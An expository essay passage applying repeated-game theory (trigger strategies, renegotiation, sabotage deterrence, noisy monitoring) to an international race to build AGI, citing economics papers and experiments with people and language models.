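|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 3.13 | 3.45 | 0.85 | 1.25 | no level is enough |
| 0.35 | 3.85 | 3.74 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 79% |
| 0.50 | 5.00 | 4.20 | 1.60 | 2.00 | 33% |
| 0.90 | 25.00 | 12.20 | 9.60 | 10.00 | 3% |

Once δ passes 0.32, the choice between these plans is a stag hunt. Just above that threshold, a player needs strong evidence before trying restraint that the rival intends to do the same. A very patient player can reasonably try it with almost any rival, because the loss from being exploited for one period is small compared with the possible gain from restraint.

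Expectations can matter a great deal even when the payoffs favour restraint. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against the language model GPT-5.2 or another person. Each game had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round, and grim trigger can sustain cooperation in these games when that chance is at least 35 percent. Following grim trigger was worthwhile for a player who was at least about 27 percent confident that the partner was following it too. Without communication, people playing the chatbot cooperated in 49 percent of rounds. One conversation before the game raised this to 84 percent, although it bound neither side and changed no payoff.

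### Would the victim carry out the threat?

An equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would carry out, because if the threat works, nobody has to. Game theorists exclude such cases by requiring an equilibrium to be subgame perfect, which means that the players' strategies must be best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points reached only after a violation.

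Grim trigger meets this standard in the running example. After A cheats, both countries expect a permanent race, and B does better by racing (1.0) than by showing restraint (0.6). The threat is believable because R exceeds S. In chicken, where R is below S, A can cheat knowing that B will give way.

In Gan's formula, R would be lower than S if the chance of catastrophe when both countries race were above 53 percent instead of 40 percent. A country that thought a two-sided race was that dangerous could not credibly threaten to start one, even though it would have more reason to want restraint.

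Another punishment remains possible in chicken, where the violator stands down while the victim races. Neither side would gain by changing course alone, since each prefers giving way to a mutual race. But the same is true if the victim stands down while the violator keeps racing, and a violator that expects this outcome has no punishment to fear.

A threat can also fail because the punisher is too patient. Under tit-for-tat, each side copies the rival's last move, so after one violation the two take turns exploiting each other, getting 3.2 and 0.6 in alternate periods. In the running example, δ must be at least 0.37 for this to deter cheating. But if δ is above 0.37, the victim would do better to overlook the violation and return to restraint at once. Even exactly at the threshold, tit-for-tat fails after a period in which both have raced, because both then go on racing for ever, although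 either would gain by restraining once. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat is therefore not subgame perfect at any value of δ.

### Making punishment worthwhile

Dilip Abreu (1988) showed how to find the strongest threats that players would actually carry out. He looked for the worst punishment for each player that is itself an equilibrium, with anyone who fails to play their part in a punishment becoming the next target. Players will therefore carry out a punishment even if it hurts them, as long as doing so leads to a better future than shirking.

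If the only choices are restraint and racing, permanent racing is the harshest punishment available, because a violator can always get 1.0 by racing. Suppose that B can also impose trade sanctions for a period, which reduce A's payoff by 1.0 and B's by 0.3. After a violation, both sides race for one period while B imposes the sanctions, and then both return to restraint. If B skips the sanctions to avoid the 0.3 loss, both sides race forever and B loses 1.5 a period. B therefore carries out the punishment whenever δ is at least 0.17. The threat of this punishment deters A from cheating when δ is at least 0.28, compared with 0.32 for grim trigger, even though the punishment lasts only one period.

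Subgame perfection rules out threats that one player would abandon alone, but it still allows a threat if both players would prefer to abandon it together. Under grim trigger, both countries get 1.0 per period after a violation, though they could get 2.5 by agreeing to return to restraint. If A expects B to accept such an offer, A can cheat for 3.2 once and get 2.5 per period from then on, so the threat of a permanent race doesn't deter A.

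One answer is a punishment that the victim would not want to give up. Suppose that after cheating, A must restrain for one period while B races, and both then return to restraint. B gets 3.2 in that period, so it would not prefer an immediate return to mutual restraint, which gives it 2.5. If A refuses to submit, the punishment starts again. A prefers to submit when δ is at least 0.21, and the prospect of punishment deters A from cheating when δ is at least 0.37. Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin (1989) called agreements renegotiation-proof when the players never reach a point from which both would prefer to switch to another part of the same agreement. In an arms race, however, a government that cheated would have to let its rival pull ahead for a while, and few would do so if they feared that the lead might become permanent.

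The renegotiation objection also assumes that A still expects B to punish future violations. After a violation, A offers B a fresh start at 2.5 a period, but the offer is worth that much only if B would punish the next violation. If B forgives this one, A learns that B would not, and will break the new agreement as it broke the old one. Renegotiation is therefore a serious problem only if the two sides can forgive once and still expect punishment in future.

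In their experiment, Anwar and Georgalos found that players kept promises of conditional cooperation in 94 to 98 percent of cases, but carried out threats of punishment in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner gave them cause. Human participants made only about 14 of the roughly 560 threatening statements in that version of the experiment, however, so the figure for threats mostly describes the chatbot. People who could talk before every round did not punish at all in 68 percent of cases, a result more relevant to renegotiation. Conversation may make it easier to reach agreements and forgive violations.

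### A race that can end in any round

The usual repeated game has no winner, but the race for AGI could end when one side builds it. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models the race first as a game played once, then as a repeated game that can end in any round.

In the one-shot game, two countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner's prize exceeds the loser's by G. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a loss L, which covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

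A country that accelerates alone raises its expected prize by (0.5 − x)G but also imposes the loss L on itself and its rival. If the gain is larger than L, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the gain is smaller, the game is a coordination game with the payoff order of a stag hunt. If G is 4 and x is 0.2, for example, the gain is 1.2. A loss of 0.7 then makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a loss of 1.5 makes it a stag hunt.

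In both cases, a country whose rival has already accelerated gains the full 1.2 by following, because it will suffer the loss L anyway. The threat to rejoin the race is therefore always believable in the one-shot model. Abraham and colleagues regard chicken as generally unrealistic for AGI because they assume that a second racer adds no danger, though they say that changing this assumption would change the game. Gan assumes that a second racer doubles the danger.

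In the repeated version, each round has a fixed probability π that AGI does not arrive and the game continues. Until AGI arrives, each country collects interim returns from the AI it already has: t for racing alone, c for mutual restraint and r for mutual racing.

Abraham and colleagues first consider countries that commit to one pace until AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium if

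(1 − π)[(0.5 − x)G − L] < π(c − t).

One paper concludes that restraint is easier to sustain when the continuation probability is high. This holds only if restraint also brings the higher interim return. If racing alone earns more in the meantime, as it might for a company that releases products sooner, a higher continuation probability makes racing more attractive.

They then let countries respond to each other with grim trigger. Restraint holds if

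L + π(c − r) / (1 − π) > (1 − π)(0.5 − x)G + π(t − r).

The left-hand side is what a violator loses. It starts a permanent race, which is certain to end in the loss L, and gives up the better interim returns of mutual restraint. The right-hand side is what the violator gains, which is one round of extra interim returns and a one-round head start that helps it win the prize only if AGI arrives in that round.

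As the continuation probability π approaches 1, restraint holds whenever c exceeds r. At lower values of π, the first-mover advantage must also be modest or the shared loss large. Without interim returns, the condition reduces to L > (1 − π)(0.5 − x)G. With a loss L of 0.7 and a gain G of 1.2, restraint is impossible in the one-shot game but possible in the repeated game if π is above 0.42, that is, if AGI has less than a 58 percent chance of arriving in any given round.

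Two simplifications in the model favor restraint. Racing affects who develops AGI but not how soon it arrives, so a violator cannot shorten the time in which the rival might respond. The continuation probability also stays constant. If both countries knew that it would fall below 0.42 for good in 2030, they would expect to race from then on, and 2030 would act as a known last round. Abraham and colleagues suggest a changing probability as an extension. As it stands, the model gives more reason to expect restraint while AGI seems distant than when it seems close.

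### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

A return to racing is a mild threat against a rival that is about to win. Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) relies on a harsher threat, sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, think that states will fall into MAIM by default and that it is worth stabilising. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists forms of sabotage that include poisoning a rival's models and destroying its chip supply chains.

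Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that the threat of sabotage differs from nuclear retaliation. A saboteur acts before the project succeeds, so the threat requires neither a second strike nor proof of who carried out the attack. In the running game, sabotage lowers T itself, whereas grim trigger adds a later loss, so sabotage could deter racing even in a game played once.

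Iskander Rehman and colleagues doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state loses its project whether it halts or is sabotaged, so it may as well try. The running payoffs give a rough measure of this objection's strength. If sabotage stops A's project and does no other harm, A ends up as safe as under mutual restraint, but racing takes 0.8 off its payoff where pausing would take 0.2, which leaves it with 1.9 instead of 2.5. Racing alone then has a lower expected payoff than mutual restraint if sabotage succeeds more than 54 percent of the time. If racing reduced A's payoff no more than pausing does, only certain sabotage would remove the gain from racing.

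Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state that races anyway. Rivals could direct it at the most dangerous methods, especially fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors. Protecting a project would use up resources, and a state that continued despite the threat would reveal its intentions.

The saboteur must also be willing to act. B would get 2.5 if sabotage restored mutual restraint, compared with 1.0 from joining the race. B would therefore accept up to a 60 percent risk that sabotage leads to a war in which B loses everything. This figure is high because nuclear war is no worse than any other catastrophe in the running payoffs, and because the calculation assumes that sabotage always works. A government that feared war more than falling behind would accept much less risk.

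Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the argument into three steps, assuming the United States is in the lead. China must expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless (about 70 percent likely), it must then delay American development by at least six months through sabotage (60 percent), and the United States must back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 percent, but this is a rough estimate because, as Delaney notes, China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

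Much of the dispute is about where the line lies. Delaney points out that a state could expand its computing capacity and training runs a little at a time, so that no single step seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague lines can also deter. They note that nobody has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would provoke it to retaliate. The comparison is imperfect because an attack on a power grid is sudden, while AI progress may be gradual. David Abecassis objects instead that autonomous AI research might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before rivals could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years.

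Critics also fear a premature attack based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that MAIM would reduce it through clearer warnings and verification. Whether it would depends on how well each side can see the other's projects. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MAIM is stable only if both sides have enough of this visibility and enough capacity to sabotage those projects. The precedents for MAIM are the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and the cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. None of these shows how two evenly matched nuclear powers would behave when each could sabotage the other.

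The threat also requires AI projects to remain vulnerable. Delaney notes that a supporter of MAIM should oppose the highest level of cybersecurity for AI projects, and should want data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people. A government would find this vulnerability awkward to accept, because it also helps thieves and terrorists.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing to AGI, and think it especially plausible when a state cannot convincingly promise not to use AGI to dominate others. They accept that "carefully crafted deterrence measures" may help, but put more weight on cooperation. They also argue that a state can influence whether its rival races at all. Hendrycks and Khoja expect deterrence to come first, because they think wary states will accept inspections only once the threat of sabotage gives them a reason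 to.

### How people and language models behave in a race

Two experiments from 2026 each put players in a small AI race with no enforcer or treaty, so they test how players respond to each other.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports on 340 people who completed an online game in pairs. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player in front at the end won 100 points, but could then suffer a setback that wiped out all their earnings. The chance of a setback was 10, 60 or 90 percent multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development.

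When the maximum risk was 90 percent, two players who always chose safe development could expect about 59 points each, compared with 7 for two who never did. Even so, from the second round onwards people chose unsafe development about 56 percent of the time, almost the same as when the maximum was 60 percent. When it was 10 percent, they chose unsafe development 64 percent of the time, but the researchers added that version later and recruited a different mix of nationalities for it. The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that general attitudes to risk would predict choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

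The rival's last move did predict unsafe choices. If the rival had just chosen unsafe development, the odds that a player would do the same more than doubled. The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis after their original predictions had failed, but the association was strong and held up across different versions of the analysis. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safe development, those further behind were more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this was statistically significant only in the analysis that also accounted for a player's first move.

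People's tendency to copy an unsafe move resembles a trigger strategy. But the experiment cannot show whether they would carry out a threat that lowered their own payoff, because retaliating with unsafe development always gave them a higher payoff within the round.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. The human average was 56 percent. The strongest predictor of a player's choices was the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the players for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk for two of the Gemini models.

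In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when Pham and colleagues told the model it represented an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose unsafe development 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading.

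Such choices may not reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its comprehension of the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out the current state of the race only 37 percent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 percent. They did not give this full test to the seven models in the main comparison, so differences between those models could reflect comprehension as well as strategy.

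## What do false alarms and missed violations cost?

Suppose now neither country can see what the other did. Both see only a single public alarm, which has detection probability p and false-alarm probability q and does not show who set it off. For example, an inspectorate might compare the number of advanced AI chips leaving the world's factories with the number in declared data centres. A gap could mean one country is hiding chips, or only that a shipment is late.

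Most models of the AI race leave out false alarms. Gan's model has none. Dasdan gives an exact condition under which a trigger strategy sustains cooperation in repeated play, but lists false alarms as an open problem.

### When one alarm starts a permanent race

Under grim trigger, the first alarm now starts a permanent race. Let V be the total value of this agreement to a country while it lasts. The country gets C now. In the next period the agreement continues with probability 1 − q, and otherwise the race begins:

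V = C + δ[(1 − q)V + qR / (1 − δ)].

With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.05, V is 20.3, compared with 25 when there are no false alarms. Multiplying by 1 − δ gives an average payoff per period of 2.03 instead of 2.5. False alarms eliminate almost a third of the gain from restraint even if nobody ever cheats. The chance that a false alarm ends the agreement within ten periods is 40 percent.

A country that cheats once gains T − C and raises the chance of an alarm from q to p. Restraint is at least as good when

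T − C ≤ δ(p − q)[V − R / (1 − δ)].

The term in square brackets is what a country loses when the agreement ends, about 10.3 in the example. If p is 0.5, a country that cheats once gains 0.7 but loses 4.19 on average, so both countries comply. They would still comply with a much worse alarm, but once p falls below about 0.125, a country gains more than it loses by cheating. Countries must also be more patient to maintain restraint when monitoring is noisy. With p at 0.5 and q at 0.05, δ must be at least 0.52, compared with 0.32 when each country sees the other's conduct perfectly.

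Missed violations alone do much less damage than false alarms. Without false alarms, a detection probability of 5.2 percent would be enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9, and compliant countries would get the full 2.5 because the punishment would never begin. A low detection rate makes deterrence harder, but it doesn't reduce compliant countries' payoffs as long as deterrence holds. False alarms reduce those payoffs directly. They also weaken deterrence, because a country has less to lose from ending an agreement that will soon end anyway.

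For that reason patience cannot make up for a very bad alarm. With q at 0.05, the agreement lasts 20 periods on average, so even a country that barely discounts the future loses at most 20 × 1.5 = 30 when it ends. In general the largest possible loss is (C − R) / q, and substituting this into the condition for restraint gives

p / q ≥ 1 + (T − C) / (C − R),

which is about 1.47 with the running payoffs. An outside enforcer needed the same ratio to set a fine that both deterred cheating and won consent.

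Permanent punishment also hurts very patient countries the most. At δ = 0.99, the same rule gives them an average of only 1.25, because they put a lot of weight on the eventual arms race.

### Why the innocent have to be punished

The economists Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, worked out how an agreement can survive false alarms. They studied a cartel, a group of firms that agree to produce less to keep the price high. Each firm would gain by secretly producing more than its share. The others cannot see its output, only the market price, which falls when a firm cheats but also when demand is weak.

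The firms agree on a trigger price. As long as the market price stays above it, each firm keeps to its share. When the price drops below it, they all produce at the ordinary competitive level for a fixed number of periods, whatever happens to the price, and then return to the agreement. A firm that overproduces earns more today but makes this price war more likely. If the firms set the trigger price and the length of the price war correctly, the expected loss cancels out the gain and no firm cheats.

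Every price war therefore punishes firms that have done nothing wrong. The firms know this, because each can work out that compliance was in every other firm's interest and that a low price must be due to weak demand. Green and Porter explain that if firms ignored low prices, overproducing would no longer carry any risk, and each firm would start to cheat. No single firm gains by sitting out the price war either, because producing at the competitive level is its best choice while the others do so.

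Two countries with a shared alarm are in the same position. After an alarm, A and B may both be confident that a late shipment caused it, but if they let it pass for that reason, they will have the same reason to let the next one pass. Both would like to forgive, and the temptation is harder to resist than after a real violation because forgiveness seems fair as well as convenient. In practice, a government would seldom be so sure that its rival was innocent. Its suspicion would make the punishment easier to carry out but harder to end on schedule.

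Donald Wittman brought detection errors into the formal study of arms control in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection* (1989). A price war costs a cartel's firms some profit that they can earn back later, but a period of racing between military powers may carry a risk of catastrophe. The running payoffs include that risk in R, but still rely on both countries surviving to restore the agreement afterwards.

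In Green and Porter's model, a sudden fall in prices followed by a sudden recovery is part of what holds a cartel together. Economists had usually taken such episodes as a sign that the cartel had collapsed and formed again, or that it was fighting off a new competitor. Similarly, a short return to racing would not prove that an arms agreement had failed.

Their main example is the cartel that set American rail freight rates in the 1880s. In their hypothetical industry, each week of cooperation has a 2.5 percent chance of triggering a ten-week price war, so about 40 weeks of cooperation precede each war. They note that Porter's estimates for the railways were roughly the same. However, the model may fit the railway data less well than this similarity suggests. Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) report in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* that Ellison (1994) reanalyzed the data and found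 evidence of secret price cutting, which should not happen in the model. The punishments he estimated were also too weak to deter it.

Green and Porter point out that a cartel may do best by requiring less restraint from its members. The firms give up some profit in normal times, but cheating becomes less tempting, so price wars can be rarer and shorter. The same applies to an arms limit. Suppose a looser limit lowers the payoff from mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.45 but cuts the gain from cheating from 0.7 to 0.4. If an alarm is only three times as likely after a violation as after compliance, the looser limit yields up to 2.25 on average, compared with up to 2.15 for the strict one.

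### How long should a race last?

These averages come from a formula for the least costly punishment. Suppose that an alarm starts a punishment that takes L off each country's future, measured in today's payoffs. Cheating raises the chance of this loss by p − q, so deterrence requires L to be at least (T − C) / (p − q), which is 1.56 in the running example. A compliant country suffers the loss with probability q in each period, which costs it at least 0.08. The best average payoff is therefore

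C − (T − C) / (p/q − 1),

or 2.42. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, established this limit for games in which a bad signal leads to a punishment shared by everyone. It does not depend on the discount factor, once players are patient enough to reach it.

The figure of 1.56 is also the smallest fine that deterred cheating when the game was played once, and that fine cost an honest player 0.08 on average. A permanent race takes away far more than that fine. The table compares several responses to an alarm, with δ = 0.9, p = 0.5 and q = 0.05. Cheating once gains 0.7, so a response deters it only if the expected loss in the last column is at least 0.7.

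| Response to an alarm | Average payoff if both comply | Expected loss from cheating once |
|---|---|---|
| Race for one period | 2.44 | 0.58 |
| Race for two periods | 2.38 | 1.06 |
| Race for five periods | 2.27 | 2.10 |
| Race for ever | 2.03 | 4.19 |
| Race for ever after one alarm in eight, chosen by lottery | 2.42 | 0.72 |

A race must last at least two periods to deter cheating. Limiting it to two periods recovers about three-quarters of the payoff lost in a permanent race. The two countries could adjust the punishment more finely by holding a public lottery after each alarm to decide whether to start a permanent race. If the chance of a race is one in eight, the threat is just enough to deter cheating, and the average payoff is almost at its limit. Holding a two-period race after about 64 percent of alarms would do equally well, and governments would probably find it easier to accept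 than a small risk of a permanent race.

Whichever method the countries use, they have to see the same draw, or one side's punishment could look to the other like a violation.

A punishment could also end when the signals improve. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, analyses a prisoner's dilemma in which both players restrain after a good signal and race after a bad one. His payoffs are 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual restraint, 0 for mutual racing and −1 for restraint alone. Suppose the chance of a good signal is 90 percent when both restrain, 50 percent when one does and 15 percent when neither does. The rule is then an equilibrium only if δ is between 0.87 and 0.91. Less patient players cheat, while more patient ones restrain even during the punishment, because this raises the chance of a good signal that would end it. A punishment of fixed length avoids this problem because players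 cannot shorten it.

### Can a cleverer punishment do better?

Green and Porter studied one kind of strategy, and a more complicated one might have done better. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, found a way to settle such questions without examining every possible strategy. They describe an equilibrium by what the players do now and the future payoff that follows each possible signal. These future payoffs serve as rewards and punishments. No court enforces them, so they must be payoffs that the players can reach in an equilibrium of the remaining game.

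The running example needs only two average payoffs, 1.0 and 2.42. Two countries that race now and expect 1.0 afterwards get 1.0, and neither gains by restraining alone. Two countries that restrain now can expect 2.42 if there is no alarm, and a lottery between 2.42 and 1.0 if there is one. This deters cheating and gives them 2.42 on average. Both payoffs can therefore be sustained by promising only 1.0 or 2.42 afterwards. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti call such a set of payoffs self-generating, and show that the players can achieve every payoff in it.

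Abreu and colleagues also prove a "bang-bang" result: the best agreements can be built so that after each signal the players move to either the best equilibrium or the worst. Under certain conditions, an efficient agreement must have this form. They also prove that the range of achievable average payoffs grows or stays the same as players become more patient.

This favours reserving severe punishment for the strongest evidence when an inspectorate has detailed readings. Suppose the inspectorate splits the running example's alarm into two grades. A red alarm sounds with probability 0.20 after a violation and 0.005 after compliance, and an amber alarm accounts for the remaining 0.30 and 0.045. If the countries ignore amber alarms and punish red ones more harshly, the best average payoff rises from 2.42 to 2.48. They miss more violations, since only one in five now leads to punishment, but they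 punish the innocent a tenth as often. A rare but heavy penalty deters a government only if it judges the probabilities correctly.

### Evidence that identifies the violator

All the schemes described so far involve some waste, because an arms race hurts both countries and the alarm does not show which of them is responsible. The waste largely disappears if the evidence indicates which country is responsible.

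Suppose again that each country has its own meter, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05. Whenever A's meter raises an alarm, A gives B trade concessions that lower A's payoff by 1.6 and raise B's by 1.6. B does the same for A when B's meter raises an alarm. When both comply, each country gives up 0.08 per period on average and receives 0.08, so it keeps the full 2.5 and false alarms don't lower its average payoff. If A cheats, it gets 3.2, gives up 0.8 on average and receives 0.08, for a total of 2.48, so cheating is no longer worthwhile. Either country could refuse to make the concessions, but both would see the refusal, and a permanent race could follow. Under that threat, a country prefers to make the concessions when δ is above 0.52.

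*The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, 1994) proves a much more general result that needs no payments. If players are patient enough, they can come as close as they like to any outcome that the folk theorem allows under perfect monitoring, including full cooperation. The central condition is that different players' violations can be distinguished using the signals. For any two players, there must be some pattern of behaviour from which no deviation by one produces the same signal probabilities as a deviation by the other. A single shared alarm fails this condition if it sounds with probability p whether A or B has cheated. An audit of each country's reported computing power could meet it.

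The players in this result compensate each other through their future conduct. After an alarm against A, for instance, A might restrain for a period while B exceeds the limit. This lowers the two countries' combined payoff by 1.2 compared with mutual restraint, whereas a period of mutual racing lowers it by 3.0. Patient countries can reduce the loss further by keeping a running balance, because false alarms against one side tend to offset those against the other.

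Without payments, the countries can approach an average of 2.5 each but never reach it. As Levin explains, an average of exactly 2.5 would require mutual restraint in every period, regardless of the signals. Each country would then cheat, because the signals would have no consequences.

Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, apply the theorem to firms that have agreed to tell one another about cyberattacks. Each firm would rather learn from the others than admit its own breaches, and nobody can fully check what a firm has left out. They find that a public system that rates each firm's reports, even imperfectly, can sustain honest disclosure if the firms are patient. Without such a system, firms can still cooperate if they have a platform for sharing their private judgments of one another. In arms control, that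 would mean pooling each side's intelligence findings, which governments are often reluctant to do because it can reveal their sources.

### Waiting for a pattern

The two countries could wait for several alarms before reacting. Suppose they review 20 periods at a time and start a race if there have been at least five alarms. The chance that a given review leads to a race is then about 0.3 percent if both comply throughout, and above 99 percent if one cheats in every period.

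However, a country that cheats in just one of the 20 periods raises the chance of a race from 0.3 to 0.8 percent. At δ = 0.9, it would lose at most 13.5 even if the race were permanent, so its expected loss from cheating is less than 0.07, while its gain is 0.7. A long review catches persistent cheating almost without error but barely punishes occasional cheating.

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026) find a similar trade-off in *Test-then-Punish*, using more advanced statistical methods. Their players agree to choose at random with certain probabilities, as an inspectorate does when it promises to inspect 51 percent of the time, but can see only each other's actual choices. Each player keeps testing whether the others' choices fit the agreed probabilities, and switches permanently to punishment once they clearly do not.

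One version of the test runs continuously. It keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a level set in advance, however long the game lasts, and it detects a steady violator in a finite time on average. But it doesn't deter a player who adjusts its cheating to how the test is going. The other version divides the game into blocks and tests each one separately. It deters every pattern of cheating, and players would carry out its punishments, but it gives no guarantee about false punishment over the whole game. Capitaine and colleagues suggest that players who care most about fairness or dislike risk may prefer the first version. The second seems safer for two military rivals, who would study the test for weaknesses.

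### How people behave when signals are noisy

Aoyagi and Fréchette tested the theory in the laboratory with a repeated prisoner's dilemma that lasted ten periods on average. After each period, both players saw the same number, which tended to be higher when they had cooperated. They varied the noise in this number across five versions of the game, from none to so much that the number carried no information. In a sixth version, people played only once. In theory, players could sustain some cooperation at the three lowest levels of noise and none at the two highest.

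Cooperation fell as noise increased, but less steeply than the theory predicts. People cooperated less than they could have when there was little noise, and more than the theory allows when there was a lot. With experience, they moved closer to the prediction, cooperating more when noise was low and less when it was high.

The extra cooperation under heavy noise is weak evidence that threats work better than the theory suggests, because players cooperated no more than players did in the game played once, where cheating could not be punished later. Some people evidently cooperate even when no threat deters them from cheating, but a government deciding whether to trust a rival could not count on the rival to do the same.

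How long people punish varies across experiments. In Aoyagi and Fréchette's data, the best-fitting rule in all but one noise condition was to cooperate if the latest signal was above some threshold and defect if it was below, so a single good signal could end a punishment. Rojas, in *The Role of Information and Monitoring on Collusion*, found harsher behaviour in an experiment modelled on Green and Porter's cartel. Demand was medium 60 percent of the time and high or low 20 percent of the time each, and players in the noisy version could not tell a rival's cheating from weak demand. Their choices fitted permanent price wars better than the temporary ones for which the theory is known. Rojas also found that seeing the rival's actions was critical for cooperation, while information about demand did not help and sometimes hurt.

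Other experiments found more tolerance. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which chance reversed a player's intended move, in most versions one time in eight. Where cooperation was an equilibrium, the successful strategies let a first apparent defection pass, and many returned to cooperation after punishing. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2019), Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette changed only what players could see of each other's past moves. People sustained cooperation whether they saw these moves perfectly, through a shared noisy signal or through private noisy signals. Their strategies were more complex and more lenient under noise, which partly offset the harm it did.

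A player who expects leniency after the first alarm can cheat until that alarm sounds. Leniency may therefore work better among students playing for small sums than between governments that look for opportunities to cheat.

Clear evidence of guilt may not increase cooperation if it also makes people less forgiving. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) reports an experiment with 144 students at the University of Konstanz, 136 of whom were included in the analysis. Each student played seven repeated games. Players chatted for two minutes before each game, which had an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round. Two public signals, one for each player's move, were wrong 20 percent of the time. In one version the errors were independent. In the other, the signals always matched if both players had made the same move, so a player who had cooperated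 and saw a mismatch knew that the partner had defected.

If players in the second version start punishing only after a mismatch, the chance of an alarm is 68 percent when one of them defects and zero when both cooperate. If players in the first version start punishing after any bad signal, the chance is 84 percent when one defects and 36 percent when both cooperate. Cooperation was therefore an equilibrium in the second version but not in the first, where it would have required slightly more patient players.

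More than half of the participants in the second version understood the value of a mismatch and used it, most of them by defecting for ever once they saw one. Yet participants in the second version cooperated no more than those in the first. Many punished permanently once they had proof of a defection, while those in the first version, who could never be certain, gave their partners the benefit of the doubt. The theory of identification assumes that both sides use better evidence to punish more precisely, but these participants mostly used it to punish without forgiveness.

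The size of the punishment also matters. In *Imperfect Public Monitoring with Costly Punishment* (2012), Ambrus and Greiner had group members decide over many rounds whether to contribute to a common fund, and let them pay to reduce one another's earnings. When everyone could see who had contributed, stronger punishments raised average earnings, even after subtracting the cost of punishing. When the record of contributions contained errors, punishments of ordinary strength left groups worse off than no punishment. Severe punishments left earnings roughly the same as no punishment, because the gains from extra cooperation only just covered the cost of punishing.

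## How precise must monitoring be, and can there be too much of it?

False alarms and missed violations both reduce what an agreement can achieve, so more precise monitoring should help. Michihiro Kandori (1992) proved that when both players see the same signal, making it more precise never shrinks the set of payoffs they can sustain in equilibrium. In his comparison, one signal is more precise than another if someone could produce the second by adding random errors to the first.

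The proof relies on players' ability to discard information. Suppose that an inspectorate's alarm has a detection probability of p = 0.50 and a false-alarm probability of q = 0.05, and that a faulty transmitter replaces one reading in ten with a coin toss. The detection probability stays at 0.50, but the false-alarm probability rises to 0.095, and the best average payoff under a shared punishment falls from 2.42 to 2.34. Once the transmitter is repaired, the two countries can still do everything they did before by tossing the coin themselves in public, but they can raise the payoff back to 2.42 by using the readings unaltered.

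Kandori's result ranks two signals only when one is a degraded copy of the other, and many signals are not related that way. Which monitor is better then depends on how patient the countries are. Patient countries did better by acting only on the inspectorate's red alarms (p = 0.20 and q = 0.005) than by acting on all its alarms. But when countries are less patient (δ = 0.6), a trigger strategy based on all alarms deters cheating, while one based on red alarms does not, because red alarms catch too few violators.

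### How much precision does restraint need?

Kandori's result ranks signals but sets no minimum. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derive one. In any equilibrium of a repeated game with imperfect monitoring, and for any way of cheating,

g ≤ √[ δ/(1 − δ) × χ² × V ].

Here g is the average amount per period that a player would gain from cheating if nobody reacted. The term δ/(1 − δ) measures patience. It is 1 when δ is 0.5 and 9 when δ is 0.9. V is the variance of the player's payoff over the course of the game. The remaining term, χ² (chi-squared), measures how easily the signals reveal the cheating. For an alarm that either sounds or stays silent, it equals

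χ² = (p − q)² / [q(1 − q)].

The ordinary alarm has a χ² of 4.26. An alarm with p = 0.75 and q = 0.30 has the same difference between p and q, but its χ² is only 0.96, because frequent false alarms make an alarm weaker evidence. If false alarms never happen, χ² is infinite and the limit disappears.

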